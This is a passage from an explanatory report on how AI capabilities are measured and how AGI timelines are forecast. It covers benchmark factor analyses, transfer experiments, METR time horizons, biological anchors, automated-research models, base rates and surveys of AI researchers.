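Test scores would rise and fall together if all the tests drew on one underlying ability, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small abilities could have the same effect. If there are 100 independent skills and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Five such tests would have a general factor that accounts for 60% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though none of the skills is general.

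Language models' scores on different tests are also correlated for other reasons. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from this text will know more law and more chemistry. Laboratories also work simultaneously on raising scores on all the benchmarks that their customers and rivals follow.

Because later models are better, almost any two tests will correlate if researchers pool weak models from 2023 with strong ones from 2025, even if the scores of models released in the same month are unrelated. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of Krakauer's five tests. To remove this trend, Krakauer predicted each model's scores from its release date and then analysed how far the real scores were above or below the predictions. The general factor's share among 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, so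 progress over time explains part of the factor but not most of it.

Model size explains another part of the correlation between test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 reasoning tasks, which dropped to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. But a larger network may do better on many tests because it has more of some general ability, so size and general ability are compatible explanations.

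Correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations, which matters because they lead to different predictions. If a model improves at mathematics because its underlying ability has increased, it should improve at other things too, but if it improves because a laboratory gave it more mathematics to practise on, it may not.

### What the scores measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users think it measures. Benchmarks often lack it. A model can score well in mathematics because it saw the questions during training, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can make a model get it wrong. Kearns argues that researchers should treat abilities as hidden quantities and estimate them from many imperfect tests, as psychologists do with personality.

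The number of abilities researchers find in test scores depends partly on their statistical choices. With a standard method, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared, and interpreted it as mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns's own method includes model size explicitly and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%. With this method, the dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The split seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve, because a version with the curve but without model size gave nearly the same result. Kearns's method also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

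In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 models answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a description with one general factor, which rose steadily with model size, and a smaller factor for each benchmark. But when they assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. Labels such as "reasoning" are therefore only a rough guide to what the questions on a benchmark have in common.

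The study also gives a reason to distrust the highest leaderboard rankings. After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for sources of noise, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as the model's architecture, probably because of differences in training that the leaderboard didn't record.

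### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so models from different years often have few tests in common. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that the model's score on the benchmark is about

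$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, it scores 88% when its capability is two units above the difficulty and 12% when it is two units below.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 50% on a hard benchmark. If a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, the two benchmarks are four units apart, and so are the old and new models.

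The index is useful for following long-run trends, but it can't show that general capability exists, because it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else could get the same score as an all-rounder. The units are also hard to interpret. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab asks what a capability score of 2.54 is supposed to mean, and has extended the method to include human results for comparison.

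### Training on one subject and testing on others

Transfer is the improvement on one task caused by training on another. Experiments on transfer can settle questions that correlations between test scores leave open. Researchers train a model on a single subject and check whether its scores on other subjects change.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet had the usual training in following instructions. They trained some copies to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning,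 in which the model attempts the problems itself and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

| Average score on four tests of each kind | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

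(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The table overstates transfer to other kinds of reasoning, because most of the gain came from one test of planning. Scores on that test rose from 10.7 to more than 65 with either method, which suggests that the model had previously been answering in the wrong form. Without that test, imitation raised the average for other kinds of reasoning by only about one point, and reinforcement learning raised it by about ten. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore seems to have produced some real transfer, while imitation mostly made the model better at mathematics and worse at conversation.

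The result depends heavily on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of mathematics training to the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Reinforcement learning improved both at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original answers used three strategies, and after training all 16 used the same one. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier answers to that question, so training did more than narrow the range of strategies.

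Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Let F be the strategies that the training favours and V the strategies that work on some new task. In an idealised version of their theory, the probability of choosing a strategy that works becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(V) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(F \text{ and } V)}{P_{\text{before}}(F)}$$

For example, a model might set up equations 30% of the time, work backwards 20% of the time and try every possibility the remaining 50%. If mathematics training favours the first two strategies, its chance of setting up equations rises from 30% to 60%, which helps on any task that needs them. Its chance of trying every possibility falls from 50% to zero, so it fails on tasks that require this. This would explain how the same training can help with one subject and harm another, and why models with different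 habits respond to it differently.

### Why almost anything improves mathematics

Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) again used reinforcement learning, training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems each from a single subject. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The logic problems are about islands whose inhabitants always lie or always tell the truth.

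| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original text, and that practice of almost any kind made it use this knowledge. It had seen far fewer logic problems and puzzles, so it had to learn to solve them.

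Some of the gains are probably not improvements in reasoning. The science test is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored about 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it, still worse than guessing. It may have learned little more than to finish its answers and give them in the required form.

Other experiments also suggest that mathematical ability is unusually easy to improve by training on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

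The result in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) held across model sizes and families. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model corrects a student model's own answers. Training on programming or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, even though the training included no mathematics questions. The choice of teacher could matter more than the subject of the questions.

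Transfer can also fail completely. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models trained on examples from mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa. Some of these models had no earlier training on language but still wrote coherent solutions in the subject they were trained on.

A real rise in a model's mathematics score may therefore come from practice at mathematics or at something else, and neither guarantees improvement in a third subject. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which also train on many subjects at once. Training on a mix of subjects may help. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic together, it did better at logic than one trained on logic alone (95% against 88%) and slightly better at science, but slightly worse at mathematics.

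### Far transfer in people

People's scores on different tests correlate too, but training someone in one skill rarely improves unrelated ones. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who had practised remembering strings of digits for 20 months. He went from recalling 7 digits to recalling 79, largely by thinking of them as running times, but he could still remember only about six letters. Reviews by Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues found that training in chess, music or working memory has little or no effect on unrelated abilities in well-controlled studies.

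Schooling is more effective. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. Schooling is also much broader than chess practice, which fits the idea that broad training produces broad gains. This is only suggestive for models, because they learn so differently from people. But the human evidence shows that a strong general factor can exist without much transfer between the skills that make it up.

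### From test scores to paid work

High test scores may also fail to carry over to real work. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on Chollet's puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. People did not consistently prefer the models that did better on the puzzles.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a more demanding comparison, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, so high exam scores did not show that AI could do most remote work.

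Scores were much higher thirteen months later. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored about 21%. The high test scores of 2025 were therefore a poor guide to how much paid work AI could do at the time, but a better guide to the direction of progress.

The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch index helps explain why the change looked so abrupt. If success on the projects follows such a curve and capability rose at a constant rate, the score would have been only about 12% halfway between the two dates. All-or-nothing scoring also hides gradual progress, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic, because a project with one serious flaw counts as a failure.

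The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that depend on working in a team or talking to a client, so even a perfect score would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

### How abilities can be uneven despite a general factor

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5, three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain any. The models could read a complete record of their earlier moves. When they had to work from pictures, several scored close to zero on the harder version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when it also got a description in words. People who had the same kind of record averaged 0.98.

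The models also had trouble with different things than people did. In a test of abstract patterns, people got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures but only about 44% when they were strings of symbols, while the models generally did better with symbols. Across all the test conditions, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with roughly the same ones as people. Newer models may have improved on pictures, but a test that measures ability well in people may still not do so in machines.

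These gaps are compatible with the strong general factor that the same researchers found. A correlation between two tests depends on whether the same models score higher on both, and is unaffected by the difference between the average scores. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on pictures than on text, the two sets of scores would still be perfectly correlated.

The general factor also can't reveal an ability that all models lack, just as comparisons between people can't reveal the importance of a brain structure that everyone has. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, the factor would be just as strong, but a definition of AGI that requires such memory would rule out all of them.

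### What a gain on one test predicts

Given the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found, a model one standard deviation above average on one test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on another. This prediction is useful for a new model built in much the same way as the models in the sample. It is unreliable for a model trained specifically for the first test, because the correlation came from models whose scores rose for other reasons.

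The cause of a gain therefore matters more than its size. If a model improves at mathematics because it is larger or has learned from more varied text, it has probably improved at programming and science as well. If it improves by imitating worked solutions, it may have become worse at conversation. The effects of reinforcement learning are somewhere in between and depend on the model and the subject.

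Progress on narrow tasks is moderately good evidence about which of two similar models is more capable overall, but poor evidence about how close either is to AGI. Under many definitions, that depends on a model's weakest abilities, which current benchmarks may not cover. Developers could make a record score more informative by publishing what they changed in training and the model's results on tasks they had not trained it for.

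## Forecasts from trends, computing power and base rates

A benchmark score measures what an AI system can do now. Forecasting AGI also requires knowing how fast systems are improving and how far they have to go. Forecasters have tried to estimate this from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, the brain's computing power, and the number of years researchers have spent trying to build AGI. Each method assumes a link between what it measures and general intelligence, and this assumption is usually the weakest step.

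### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, describes progress in terms of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually half. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is roughly this:

1. Write self-contained tasks that a computer can score automatically. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
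2. Pay skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Have the AI attempt each task six times.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the AI's probability of success, p, from the human time, t:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

5. Find the value of t at which p is 50%.

More capable models have a higher α. The slope β describes how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. At its typical value of about 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

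A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually work several times faster. The AI's chance of success varies between tasks of that length and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

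GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. It also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

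METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, some of which are only estimates. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move a forecast by about four months at the current pace. The reanalysis could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time too.

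### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is now h and doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches H is

$$D \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it after about 9 months, around the end of August 2027. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, after about 22 months, in September 2028. If doublings took 7 months, as they did on average between 2019 and early 2025, the waits would be about 18 and 43 months.

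An employer would not be satisfied with an assistant that failed at half its projects. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, points out that GPT-5's horizon drops from 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate to 25 minutes at 80%. The fitted curve implies similar reductions for current models. The table assumes a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate.

| Success rate demanded | Horizon in November 2026 | Months until a working month | Months until a working year |
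|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 9 | 22 |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 18 | 31 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 37 | 50 |

The last row is the least certain because METR has never measured a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable.

The forecast date also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly an hour or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If that gap persisted, computer use would reach each milestone 19 to 24 months after programming. The self-driving horizon doubled only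 about every 20 months. At that pace, a horizon would take over ten years to grow from 27 hours to a working year.

The measure doesn't work for some tasks. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so METR could not estimate a meaningful horizon for video questions.

### Which horizon would count as AGI?

The method depends on the assumption that a system able to complete long software tasks can also do most other cognitive work, or soon will. METR does not claim this, and cautions that even an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because its tasks cover few fields and have clear criteria for success. The tasks also require no background knowledge of a particular workplace, so the human completion times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer.

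None of the common definitions of AGI implies a particular horizon. Even for the narrower goal of automating programming, forecasters disagree about the horizon needed and change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to think that an AI could replace a company's programmers once it had a horizon of three years at 80% success. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the four-month doubling time he assumed, this brings the forecast forward by about six months even though the trend is unchanged.

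It is also unclear whether any finite horizon is enough. A competent engineer who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, so one might say that people have no fixed limit. An AI that acquired the same ability to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes would then have an infinite horizon, and the trend would have to steepen before it got there. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches a working year after about 17 months, and the time needed for infinitely many doublings is only

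$$\frac{3.6}{1-0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a curve of this kind. But the two curves are nearly the same at first, so the better fit is only weak evidence about which one the trend will follow.

### Clean tasks and real work

Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, as they can on METR's main tasks. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

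The November update included some tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

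Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on how well AI does their own research tasks. He estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google.

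Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. How much this matters depends heavily on how many were impossible. If a tenth were, an AI would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the usual slope, this would shorten its measured horizon by slightly more than half, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would be about 32 times shorter, which would explain nearly the whole gap for OpenAI.

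Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. A constant gap of 33 to 41 times would delay every milestone by about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If this is right, software benchmarks predict neither the level nor the growth of AI's ability to do ordinary research. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this.

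### The brain's computing power

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, a method known as biological anchors. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it is a single generally intelligent system.

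It starts with an estimate of how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need per second to match the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had compared several approaches, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons. His range ran from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and Cotra used 10<sup>15</sup>. The simplest anchor multiplies this by the number of seconds in about 32 years of life:

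$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Another anchor counts all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The anchors to which Cotra gave most weight assume that developers will train a network about as large as the brain. The computation this takes is

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

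where F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, N is the number of training examples and H is how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether an attempt worked. With round figures of 10<sup>16</sup> for F and 10<sup>14</sup> for N, C is 10<sup>30</sup> if feedback comes every second and about 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> if it comes once a year.

To turn a computing requirement into a date, Cotra estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce it, how quickly computation would become cheaper and how much developers would spend. Suppose better algorithms and cheaper computation each double what a dollar can achieve every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. Effective computation then doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 2.6 years. At that rate, choosing the evolution anchor over the lifetime anchor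 delays the forecast by more than 40 years. Cotra therefore weighted the anchors and combined them, which produced a median date of around 2050.

The forecast's assumed rates of growth turned out to be far too low. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. In the same year, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán found that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computation tenfold about every 11 months. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Starting from there, effective computation would reach 10<sup>30</sup> in about 2037 at the assumed rates but in 2026 at the estimated ones. In 2022 Cotra shortened the forecast to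 a median of 2040.

Taken literally, the lifetime anchor was wrong in the other direction. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train in 2022, more than the brain performs in 32 years by Cotra's estimate, and nobody considers it transformative. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. The main idea, that computation would drive progress, has held up well. Models trained to predict the next token, which gives them immediate feedback, have also learned to do tasks that take people many hours, so the computing requirements based on very slow feedback now look too high.

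The method assumes that a network becomes as capable as a brain when it has comparable computing power and enough training. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals little about the other. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors are still useful as rough bounds, since it would be surprising if developers needed more computation than evolution had used. This defence is reasonable, but the bounds are decades apart. The elephant's neuron count is another reason for caution, because raw capacity can serve purposes other than thought.

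### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's calculation leaves out AI's own effect on the growth of computation and the progress of algorithms. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI gradually automates research and the rest of the economy, which speeds up further progress. Davidson's central guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would require about 10,000 times as much effective computation as automating 20% of them, weighted by economic value, and that going from 20% to all of them would take about three years. The model's main weakness is its estimate of this gap in computation, because nobody has seen a system that can automate all cognitive tasks.

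There is now some evidence of the feedback that Davidson described. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

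The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has the most closely watched model of this kind. The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder would need. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways of setting this requirement (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One is based on revenue, and the other, which they prefer, is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

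In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The starting value makes a large difference. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and starting from there would postpone the date to spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a figure of 4, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

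Lifland and colleagues combined the full model with their own judgement to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that one would not arrive before October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

Three months later, the group sharply revised its forecasts because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human researchers working without AI. They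 give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet most definitions of AGI, except perhaps those based on how efficiently a system learns.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent trends in a straight line or along an exponential curve gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also looked at only the simulated futures from their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

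The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. The filtered result is also hard to trust. The model gave the observation a chance of less than 4%, which is a reason to suspect the model, and Lifland and colleagues list possible faults in it. Discarding the simulated futures that didn't match the observation doesn't repair those faults, because the remaining futures follow the same rules.

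These forecasts imply AGI only if an AI that is excellent at AI research can quickly produce systems that are good at everything else. Such an AI could presumably design better training methods for many kinds of work, but it might still need data that accumulate slowly, such as the results of medical treatments or business decisions.

### Can trends be trusted?

Exponential growth eventually stops, and critics of trend-based forecasting often point out that an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early stages. METR replies that growth in time horizons shows no sign yet of slowing, and that when an S-shaped curve is fitted to early data, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. Spending on computation can't keep multiplying forever, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in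 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training computation and human research staff to slow. Automated research might compensate. A slowdown is less likely to spoil a nine-month forecast than a ten-year one.

Another objection is that equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's earlier tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that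 a steady rise in underlying ability could produce sudden jumps or long pauses in the horizon. Nobody knows whether there are similar flat stretches in difficulty among tasks that take months.

Dreyfus compared progress in AI to a monkey climbing ever taller trees to reach the moon, warning that a reliable trend may not lead to the goal. This seems too pessimistic about time horizons, because the same models have also improved at much besides programming. The objection is stronger against forecasts that assume progress in abilities with no measured trend yet, such as choosing good research questions. Forecasters could answer it by tracking those abilities separately and basing the date of AGI on the slowest one that their definition requires.

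### Base rates and Laplace's rule

Someone who distrusted all these trends could still make a forecast from the fact that people have been trying to build AGI for decades without success. In 2021 Davidson developed this approach from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived in the 18th century. Suppose that each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

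$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there have been 70 years of failure by 2026. The probability of AGI is 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years. Other choices of when to start and what to count as a trial give very different answers:

| Trial | Failures so far | Probability in the next ten years |
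|---|---|---|
| One year, starting in 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| One day, starting in 1956 | about 25,600 | 12% |
| One year, starting in 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 40% |
| One year, starting with Greek philosophy in 300 BC | about 2,325 | 0.4% |
| One year of work by one researcher, if the next decade has as many as all of history | any large number | about 50% |

Counting each day as a trial instead of each year hardly changes the forecast, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same number. Counting trials by the amount of work researchers do makes a large difference because the field is growing, so a decade with far more researchers than in the past contains many more chances of success.

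The rule's starting assumption is also implausible. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced it with a version in which the forecaster chooses the probability of success on the first trial, f:

$$\frac{m}{n+m+\frac{1}{f}-1}$$

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's original rule. If f is 1/300, close to Davidson's preferred value, the chance of success in the next ten years after 70 years of failure is 2.6%. After considering several kinds of trial, including increases in research effort and computation, Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

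This method does not measure how intelligent machines have become. It assumes that AGI could arrive on any trial and that each failure provides the same amount of evidence, so the program that played draughts in the 1950s and GPT-6 Astra count equally as failures. The result is best used as a prior and updated with other evidence by Bayes' rule. For example, if someone starts at 12% and thinks that the progress of the past two years was five times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it would be otherwise, the probability rises to about 41%. Forecasters disagree mostly about how large that factor should be.

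The count of failures also depends on the definition of AGI. The researchers who argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist would count one of the trials as a success, which would leave the rule nothing to forecast.

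## Forecasts from experts, forecasting panels and markets

Trend models depend on their makers' choices about which abilities matter and how long growth will last. Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask experts or skilled forecasters, who can weigh the evidence as they see fit. In 2026 their answers ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because the questions were worded differently.

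### Surveys of AI researchers

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked most of them when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better than people and at lower cost, and asked the others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance after 45 years for tasks and after 122 years for occupations, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

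The order of the questions probably contributed. Respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before giving one for all occupations. Their median for AI researchers was 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, and someone who gives such a figure can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. But the respondents who considered every task at once implied that AI research would be automatable within 45 years. Researchers seem to find work harder to automate when they picture a job they know well.

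*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how the answers changed when the survey was repeated.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people invited. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task had hardly changed in six years, then moved by 13 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

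Rewording the question made an even larger difference. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The even-odds date for every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave both equal weight.

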